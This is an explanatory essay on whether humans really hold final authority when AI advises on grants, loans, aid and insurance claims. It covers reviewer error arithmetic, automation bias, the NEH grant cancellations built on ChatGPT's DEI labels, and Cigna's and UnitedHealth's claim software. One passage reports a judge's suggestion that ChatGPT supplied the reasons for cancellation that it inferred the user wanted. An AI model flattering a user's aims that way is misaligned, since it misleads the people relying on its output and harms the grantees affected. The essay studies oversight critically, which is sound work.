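# Keeping Humans as the Final Judges of Who Receives Money When an AI Advises

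## What final authority means, and when human review reduces errors

Governments, charities, banks and insurers use software called allocation systems to help decide who receives money or a paid service. These systems score, rank, screen or make recommendations. One may score loan applicants, rank research proposals, check a claim for food aid or advise an insurer to refuse a treatment. Organisations that run allocation systems often say that a human makes the final decision. That person then has final authority, which is the recognised right to make the last decision on an award, refusal or payment.

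A human reviews the software's advice because the software makes mistakes, but she won't necessarily catch them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A human with final authority can fall short of that standard because she has no real control over the outcome, or because she has real control and makes the decisions worse.

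### The path of one application

Suppose a village choir asks a city arts fund for £5,000. Four hundred groups apply, and the fund can pay for 20. The choir fills in a form and uploads its accounts. Software scores all 400 applications and sends a shortlist of the top 30 to a grants officer. She approves 20, and the finance team pays them. Rejected groups may appeal.

Later reviewers cannot see some mistakes made at intake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on SNAP, the main US food aid programme, where a caseworker works out a household's benefit and an experienced colleague may review the case before any money goes out. The reviewer can check the wages the caseworker typed against the pay stub. But if the applicant never mentioned a second job, the file probably holds no trace of it, and a reviewer who has only the file will miss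 it, as will the software.

The software ranks the choir 212th, perhaps because it treated short accounts as weak ones. The officer never opens the choir's file, so her skill at judging choirs makes no difference. She formally decides all 400 applications, but she only picks 20 from the software's top 30. Of the fund's 380 refusals, 370 result from the software's ranking and ten from her judgment.

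An appeal might reverse the choir's mistaken rejection, if the choir learns why it was rejected and thinks appealing is worth the trouble. Appeals don't help when a group receives money by mistake, because that group has no reason to complain.

The same thing happens wherever software narrows the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes managers who keep formal sign-off while practical control shifts to a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. The EDPS adds that the person deciding may not notice the steering.

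### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of the gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over what happens).

Their model has a principal, such as a boss or a board, and an agent who investigates projects for her. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would do serious damage. Each party can put in effort to raise the chance of learning what every project is worth. The agent then chooses which of his findings to report, and the principal picks one project or none.

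If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and the agent's advice changes nothing. If she has not, choosing for herself risks picking the ruinous project. The agent's proposal is a better choice as long as their aims overlap to some degree, so she accepts it. The agent has then made the decision, although the principal still holds the formal right to make it. She need not be lazy or gullible to accept, because accepting is the best she can do given what she knows.

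Write *p* for the chance that the principal is informed and *q* for the chance that the agent is. Let *B* be the value to her of her own favourite project, and *a* the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*pB* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *aB*.

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.7, the principal makes the choice 10% of the time, the agent makes it 81% of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%. She can expect about 0.67*B*, compared with 0.1*B* if she ignored the agent and acted only on what she knew. This difference helps to explain why rubber-stamping is so common.

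The model also predicts how much she will investigate. The benefit to her of a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − *aq*)*B*, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or his aims move closer to hers. She therefore has a sound reason to check a good adviser less. Overload and urgency also reduce checking. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many subordinates loses control over each, and that a short deadline leads to a cursory review. A grants officer who must clear 300 files by Friday keeps formal authority over all of them but has real authority over only a few.

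The model fits software imperfectly. Its agent has his own interests and works harder when his boss interferes less, so the boss may sometimes do better to leave him alone. Overruling a scoring program does not reduce its effort, so this argument against close checking mostly doesn't apply. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes using the model for strategic AI, which might have its own incentives about what to share with a human. The arts fund's problem can arise without such incentives. A shortlist of 30 keeps 370 files from the officer whether or not the software has any aims, and the score may not match what the fund wants because of what people chose it to predict.

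Aghion and Tirole distinguish information that the other party can verify from a bare suggestion. When the information is verifiable, even an uninformed principal has some leverage, because they can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out a ruinous project. A score of 82 out of 100 is a bare suggestion, but an officer can check the budget and accounts behind it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar condition for approval in research. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

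### Sign-off, veto and affirmative choice

Suppose the choir did make the shortlist and the software recommends paying it £5,000, even though the choir disbanded in the spring and its file contains a letter confirming this.

Under sign-off, the officer receives a list of 20 names and signs at the bottom. She approves the list as a whole without making a judgement about the choir, and the money goes out. Under a veto, the fund pays all 20 groups on Friday unless she objects. If she is ill that week, or doesn't reach the choir's file until Monday, the fund still pays the choir. Under affirmative choice, the fund doesn't pay the choir until she has read its file and decided for herself, and she must be free to say no. This gives her a good chance of finding the letter.

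Paperwork can hide the difference between sign-off and affirmative choice, because both end in a signature. The US government's 2025 cancellations of humanities grants, for example, were issued under one official's name. The usual terms do not help much either. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-on-the-loop" for a person who monitors a system and steps in when needed, which is close to a veto, and "human-in-the-loop" for a person who takes an active part in the decision. In everyday use, "human-in-the-loop" could cover both the officer who signs the list and the officer who reads the file.

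A veto is also weaker if it comes after the money has moved, because reversing a payment has a cost. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse his decision later. She does so only when the mistake costs her more than the reversal. If recovering a grant takes £1,500 of staff time, the fund will let smaller losses stand. Objecting before payment is easier, but the EDPS notes that operators may still hold back because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later turns out to have been right.

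### Automation bias and the opposite failing

An officer who does open the file may still follow the software's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition in a discussion of hiring, and it covers both omission and commission errors. The officer makes an omission error if she overlooks the choir's letter because the software raised no flag. She makes a commission error if she follows the software's recommendation to refuse a sound application despite what the file shows.

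The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on who is doing the task. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence or none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare call workers who had seen faulty risk scores. They still sent forward around 30% of the cases shown as lowest risk, apparently because they drew on other information.

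People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers who think independently therefore don't necessarily make better decisions, and any estimate of the effect of review has to count the correct recommendations they overrule.

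### When review leaves fewer errors

In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer reads all of them and corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 40. She also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 sound recommendations, which adds 45. The total is now 85 errors, 15 fewer than without her review. Trials in lending and poverty aid have measured how real reviewers perform.

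The table shows variations of the example. In the last row, the reviewer reads only the 200 cases that a risk score flags. Those cases contain 60 of the 100 errors.

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Corrected | Newly made | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors, reviewer reads everything | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 100 errors, reviewer reads one case in ten at random | 100 | 6 | 4.5 | 98.5 |
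| 20 errors, reviewer reads everything | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 100 errors, reviewer reads the 200 riskiest cases | 100 | 36 | 7 | 71 |

In the row with 20 errors, the AI has improved and the reviewer is as good as before, but her review nearly triples the number of mistakes.

The general condition is short. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that she wrongly reverses. For every case she reads, she removes *d* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). Review leaves fewer errors when

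*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, if the AI's error rate is 10%, the reviewer corrects errors in 6% of cases and introduces them in 4.5%, so review reduces errors overall. If the error rate is 2%, she corrects errors in 1.2% of cases and introduces them in 4.9%, so review increases errors. Review reduces errors only when *e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*), a threshold of about 7.7% for this reviewer. Below that, accepting the recommendations would result in fewer errors, unless she becomes more careful about reversing them.

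The threshold applies to the cases she actually reads, so targeting works well in the last row, where those cases have an error rate of 30%. Chohlas-Wood's simulation relies on the same effect. It assumes that an AI tool flags possible errors in food aid cases and that 80% of the flags are correct. Under the main assumptions, reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool would be that accurate, and Chohlas-Wood describes generative AI's effectiveness at this task as largely unproven.

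*d* and *f* also tend to rise and fall together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell errors from sound outputs) and her response bias (how readily she reports an error). Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious changes her response bias, so she catches more errors but also rejects more sound recommendations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that rejecting everything would detect every error. In the example, it would also turn 900 sound recommendations into mistakes. A high detection rate alone is therefore very weak evidence that review works.

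*d* may fall as the AI improves, because errors become rarer and, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. The reviewer facing 20 errors in 1,000 may well catch fewer than 60% of them. The paper also cautions that a lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer errors. If applications triple while the error rate halves, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

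### Counting harm instead of errors

So far every error has counted the same, but decisions about money can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful refusal denies money to someone who should have received it, and a wrongful award gives money to someone who should not have. A wrongful refusal usually harms a family that needs food or treatment far more than a wrongful award harms the budget. Official measures do not always reflect this difference. The SNAP payment error rate adds dollars overpaid to dollars underpaid, and from October 2027 states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefit costs.

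If half of the 100 errors in the earlier example are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful awards, and each refusal counts as much as five awards, the harm before review is 50 × 5 + 50 = 300 units. The weight of five is a value judgement, and other people would choose differently. The reviewer corrects 60% of each kind, which leaves 20 of each, or 120 units of harm. If all 45 of her new errors are wrongful awards, the total rises to 165. Review then reduces the harm by 45%, although it reduces the number of errors by only 15%, from 100 to 85.

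That result depends on her erring on the side of generosity. If her 45 new errors were all wrongful refusals, harm would rise to 120 + 225 = 345. With 20 initial errors instead of 100, even the generous reviewer increases harm, from 60 to 73.

The shortlist also matters here. Suppose the AI recommends 300 awards and 700 refusals, with 50 errors in each group, and the reviewer sees only the recommended awards. She corrects 30 wrongful awards but turns 12.5 sound awards, on average, into refusals. Errors fall from 100 to 82.5, slightly fewer than if she read every case. Harm rises from 300 to 332.5, because she adds 12.5 wrongful refusals to the AI's 50, which she never sees. An organisation that has a human confirm every award but lets refusals through unread may therefore be increasing harm while its error count falls.

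A fixed budget changes the result again. The 30 wrongful awards the reviewer cancels fund the 30 wrongful refusals she reverses, but there is no money for her 45 new awards, so each displaces another applicant. If all 45 displaced applicants deserved their money, harm is 165 + 225 = 390, well above its level before review. If 27 of them did, review leaves harm unchanged.

All of these figures assume that the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors, whatever those errors are. But the errors a good system still makes may be the ones that also fool people. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people that commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Reviewers accepted under 10% of the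 false matches at the laxer security settings, but over 20% at the strictest setting tested, where an algorithm makes fewer false matches and the faces in those that remain look more alike.

The same reviewers rejected about a third of the genuine matches. With a detection rate of 79% and a wrongful reversal rate of 33%, the condition above implies that review reduces total mistakes only when more than about 29% of the matches are false. The experiment probably overstates how readily reviewers reject matches, because three-quarters of the pairs they saw showed different people and the genuine matches were the least similar ones the algorithms would accept. This design less easily explains why reviewers' rate of accepting false matches differed almost twofold between four algorithms of comparable accuracy. A detection rate measured on one system may therefore not hold for another, even with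 the same reviewers.

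## Humanities grants cancelled over an official's signature

Unlike the reviewer in these examples, Michael McDonald had no power to correct the mistakes he found in the spring of 2025. He was acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. At the start of April, more than 1,400 holders of NEH grants received notices ending their funding, worth over $100 million in total. The notices had McDonald's name typed as the signature, although he had objected to some of the cancellations and had not typed it himself.

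Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued the NEH and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump had set up in the Executive Office of the President that January. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her account draws on the officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so readers can follow the list of cancelled grants from its first draft to the final notices.

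### How the NEH normally decides

Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to make grants. Except for some small grants, the chair must first receive a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chair and 26 private citizens with knowledge of the field or a commitment to it. Outside experts read the applications before the Council does. American Council of Learned Societies' *[Proposed] Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which sets out the plaintiffs' side of the case, states that over 1,000 experts on more than 200 panels review over 5,500 applications a year, or about 27 per panel. Three to six experts grade each application separately, discuss it together, then separately give final ratings. NEH staff add their own recommendations, the Council reviews the result and the chair decides.

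Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who had served as acting chair, testified that chairs accept the Council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust peer review. But the Council's advice on grants does not bind the chair, who can fund a project the Council rejected or turn down one it recommended.

Cancelling a grant was rare. In roughly two decades at the agency, Wolfson could recall only a couple of cases, and in those the grantee had broken the terms of the award. The rule about waiting for the Council covers new awards, so McDonald did not necessarily have to consult the Council before ending a grant. But McMahon reads the rest of the statute as leaving any action against a grantee to the chair, who must consider what that particular grantee did.

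### Building the list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". A February order gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with DOGE.

NEH staff first reviewed the awards made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" according to how closely it seemed to relate to the subjects in the orders. The agency did not cancel any awards based on these ratings alone.

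On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met McDonald and Wolfson. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration, and neither had experience running a grant programme or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the descriptions of NEH grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later accepted that the headings reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. On the day of the meeting Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent, which he presumed the government could recover.

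Wolfson sent the staff ratings the next day, and the two men used them as a starting point. For each grant, they looked at a short description, the amount awarded and the money still outstanding. Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications or visit the projects' websites, and that he considered the descriptions thorough.

Fox then returned to the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters total. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

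This step was likely to produce mistakes, nearly all of them against the grantee. Fox was rechecking grants that staff had already cleared, so a new answer could only add grants to the list. His standard was also very easy to meet, because most work in the humanities concerns some group of people and their culture, and a generous reader could connect almost any of it to diversity. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. She did not base this inference on a test, and ChatGPT did answer "No" for some grants.

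Finally, Fox merged the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers. In the resulting spreadsheets, each grant had a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a short "DEI Rationale", which he had copied word for word from ChatGPT.

### Two misclassified grants

One project on the spreadsheet, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of industrial lobbying. Its author wanted to show how the plastics industry had persuaded or pressured city governments between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite their building codes and waste rules, using evidence from New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. ChatGPT answered "Yes". Its explanation repeated that the industry had influenced local officials and affected waste management, and ended with the tag "#DEI", but did not connect the project to any disadvantaged group or to diversity in any other sense.

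The other project came from a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. The library owns old flap books, which have parts for the reader to lift, and it wanted to test a way of digitising them that kept the flaps working. ChatGPT again answered "Yes", on the grounds that the project would fill a gap in digitisation practices and so promote inclusivity in digitisation. It had apparently treated a technical problem with scanning books as a social one. When lawyers showed McDonald ChatGPT's explanation at his deposition, he said it mischaracterised the grant.

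ChatGPT's errors were much easier to catch than the false matches in the face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, where the faces looked alike. A person who read the description and the explanation side by side had a good chance of noticing that one did not follow from the other. But neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant for which he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the funding. As far as anyone has shown, his override rate (the share of the software's recommendations that a human changes) was zero.

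Carelessness explains only part of this, because Fox defended several of the classifications under oath. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI because the film explored an event that affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, explaining that the film focused "on a singular race". He would have given the same answer as ChatGPT for grants like this one, so more accurate software would not have helped the grantee.

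### What McDonald controlled

Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations on the list. He testified that he did not know this and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose which grants to end.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Fox added that he would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but that McDonald should say if he was no longer interested. Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House or its budget office, and he called the message a "time pressure tactic".

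McDonald replied to Fox on 1 April, arguing that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the explanation made clear it had no DEI component, and that Fox should let such projects continue. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. They also added more grants to the list just before the notices went out, including a Holocaust education grant at Seton Hall University that McDonald considered neither DEI nor a waste of money.

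DOGE staff drafted the notices and Fox sent them from an email address outside the NEH's official system. McDonald had allowed them to use his name, and he testified that "presumably the people at DOGE" typed the signature. One version gave every recipient the same reasons, including that the grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any grantee had complied. It also listed McDonald's email address for urgent questions.

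He could therefore read the list, object to it and decide whether to let his name be used, but he could not remove a grant from it. Refusing the use of his name might not have stopped the cancellations either, since McMahon takes Fox's message of 31 March to mean that DOGE would go ahead with or without him. Other NEH officials gave similar accounts at the time. The director of research programmes wrote to grantees that DOGE had terminated their fellowships and that "this was not an agency decision".

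McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but he had trouble explaining the decisions. For instance, he did not know why a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia had survived when others had not. McMahon treats this as evidence that McDonald had not made the choice. This test is useful in other cases too, because a person who has decided between two applications should be able to explain how they differed.

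DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived. Most of these were archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. Many people who lost grants had planned a year around them. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had a $60,000 fellowship for a book about consciousness and lost the rest of it three months into the year. She alleges that the grant's terms had required her to take leave from teaching.

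### The government's case and the ruling

The government argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce discretionary spending. It said that a newly elected administration may change priorities and that the constitution does not require the state to fund every kind of speech. It maintained that McDonald had made the final decision and DOGE had only advised him. It also argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims instead.

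McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The most important one here is that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the legal powers of the people who made them. Courts apply this doctrine narrowly, and it does not cover an official who merely misjudges how to use a power she has. McMahon held that DOGE had no power over NEH grants at all. Congress had given it none, and the president's orders told DOGE staff to advise agency heads. In a separate case, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". In her view, the two DOGE advisers were no longer giving advice when they overruled McDonald, the head of the agency, and his signature could not make their decision his.

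Her second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may decline to fund a subject, especially when Congress has told it to, but it may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the views it thinks the project expresses or associates the project with the previous president. Here, Congress had instead directed the NEH by statute to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities.

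The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against treating people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. The government said it had been pursuing merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no sign that anyone at DOGE had compared the merit of any two projects. She contrasted two grants for work with veterans. ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a programme on war literature for veterans and serving military members, with separate forums for West Texas residents.

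According to McMahon, the government also suggested that any judgement about viewpoint was ChatGPT's and not its own. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the government's argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing court cases that an AI made up, and who cannot escape a penalty by blaming the software. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence. If McDonald had the authority and ChatGPT made the classifications, then Fox and Cavanaugh were responsible for neither, even though they ran the whole process.

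The ruling does not make it unlawful to use ChatGPT in decisions about grants. The plaintiffs also claimed that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary and therefore illegal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim, partly because it was uncertain whether her court could hear it. The case therefore leaves open whether an agency may cancel a grant that no human has properly considered, if the right official signs and the reasons are constitutional.

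Only a lawsuit established who had decided. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, which contained nothing about DOGE's part in the cancellations, the keyword searches or ChatGPT. At that stage McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers. She ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. After considering these and the testimony, she decided the same claim in the plaintiffs' favour. A rejected applicant with only a signed letter would have had very little chance of learning any of this.

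Even after the ruling, some accounts of the case still attribute the cancellations to McDonald, the official whose signature they carried. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that McDonald sent the letters. Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, says he cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates.

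The judge permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note from the following week, says the government must reinstate the grants and may not use the money for anything else. The grantees may still have had to wait for their money, because according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the order requires the government to withdraw the letters but not to pay immediately. WTOP News reported on the evening of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. An appeal could well depend on which court should hear the case, because two emergency Supreme Court orders in 2025 favoured the government on that point in other disputes over cancelled grants.

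### Which human decides

Trusting AI too much was only part of the problem in this case. One person used ChatGPT to produce hundreds of reasons for cancelling grants without reading a single application, and those reasons made the list look as though someone had considered each project.

The cancellations did not depend on ChatGPT. Fox had compiled his list of "Craziest Grants" before he met the NEH's leaders, and McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate" after the Biden years. A "No" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled solely because of a supposed link to DEI. DOGE's lists named about 1,477 grants, so roughly 400 were listed without that justification. Even if a perfect classifier had found no connection between the flap books and DEI, the library might still have lost its grant.

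These grants were also under human control. Fox and Cavanaugh could have spared any project they liked, which is more power than most people have when they sign off on a computer's recommendations. But they had no legal right to make the decision and had not read the applications. McDonald had that right and could recognise some of the errors, but real authority had passed to the two men from DOGE, and he could not act on what he saw. A promise that "a human makes the final decision" would have been true throughout but protected nobody, because it does not specify which human decides.

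A final decision-maker does not have to do all the checking herself, as the ordinary process shows. A chair who accepts more than 90% of the Council's recommendations is also relying heavily on other people's work. But unlike in McDonald's case, those people have read the applications, and a grant does not go ahead if she says no. An acceptance rate shows neither of these things, so it is weak evidence about whether a human is really in charge.

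It is harder to say how much would have changed if McDonald had been in control. He would probably have kept the flap books, the Colfax documentary and the Holocaust education programme, since he testified that none of them was DEI. But his email of 1 April objected only to cancellations where the explanation plainly failed, and he does not seem to have opposed the wider plan to start afresh, so many of the 1,477 grants might have been cancelled anyway. Nor would his control necessarily have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon's finding that DOGE exceeded its powers depends on who made the decision, but her other two findings depend on the reasons for it. If McDonald had read every application himself and then cancelled the same grants because they dealt with Black or Jewish history, he would still have violated the constitution.

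## Health insurance claims reviewed in seconds or against a target

McDonald recognised some of the bad cancellations but could not stop them. A doctor who reviews claims for a US health insurer has both the training to judge a treatment and the power to approve it when software suggests a refusal. Patients have sued two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that Cigna's doctors took no time to judge claims and that UnitedHealth replaced its doctors' judgment with a computer's forecast. A news report also described UnitedHealth staff working to a target based on the forecast. Both companies deny the allegations, and neither case has gone to trial.

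### Refusals in batches of 50

US insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. Traditionally, a nurse screens a doubtful claim, and a doctor on the insurer's staff, called a medical director, decides. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reported that processing a refusal can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap blood test cost Cigna less than refusing it.

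Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks two codes on a doctor's bill, one for the procedure and one for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that it thinks justify each procedure. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list for that procedure, the software pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. In 2021, his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter with a medical director's signature. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

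By design, the PxDx software can approve a claim alone, but only a doctor can refuse one. This is a sensible place for human review because wrongful refusals usually do more harm than wrongful approvals. The dispute is about how doctors handle the claims the software doesn't approve.

According to internal records ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At three minutes per claim, she would have needed about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. Former employees said doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening any files, and one remembered clearing 50 in ten seconds.

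Cigna says this reporting misdescribes the process. Cigna (2023) calls PxDx simple software that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In a separate statement, Cigna says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, PxDx refusals are less than 1% of all claims, and doctors in its network should not pass the cost on to patients. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

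The 94% figure describes claims that no doctor sees, so it doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads the other 6%. The limit of 50 is consistent with both accounts, because a doctor could read 50 files or sign for all of them at once. At the average speed in ProPublica's report, a batch of 50 takes a minute. Cigna's better argument is that if the patient has already had the test and owes nothing, a wrongful refusal costs the treating doctor a fee, which is much less serious than leaving someone untreated. But this argument doesn't apply to patients who get the bill, as van Terheyden did.

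Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He also defended the system, saying that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each by hand would require many more doctors and make healthcare more expensive. Cigna's lawyers later quoted part of this defence in court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

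In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. It went on to add the test. If a traditional review costs $200, which is at the low end of "a few hundred dollars", reviewing all those claims would have cost about $3.6 million. On these figures, adding the test saved money only if the doctors did not properly review the claims.

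### Pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Judge Dale Drozd therefore relied on the figure of 1.2 seconds without deciding whether it was accurate.

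The plaintiffs say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that, by the plaintiffs' own account, its doctors used PxDx to refuse claims, so doctors had made the decisions. Drozd rejected this argument. He wrote that even if he gave Cigna the most generous leeway to interpret its own plan, the promise could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as unnecessary. If the doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not even have overseen the algorithm.

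Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. He weighed evidence on only one point, whether PxDx had played a part in refusing three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer swore that it had not, and the three had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd ended their claims about PxDx. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether a doctor, a list of codes or something else led to a refusal.

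In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed there a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek permission to represent all affected patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

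### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Some members get their benefits through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, a member with a broken leg may need weeks of care and physical therapy in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether the plan should keep paying for that care.

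UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that uses past experience with similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients already in a facility. They use the forecast to plan each patient's discharge and to help set dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If she can't tell whether the plan should cover the care, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides from the patient's clinical information and Medicare's rules. The company says that only these doctors refuse coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

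STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. UnitedHealth responded that the forecasting tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

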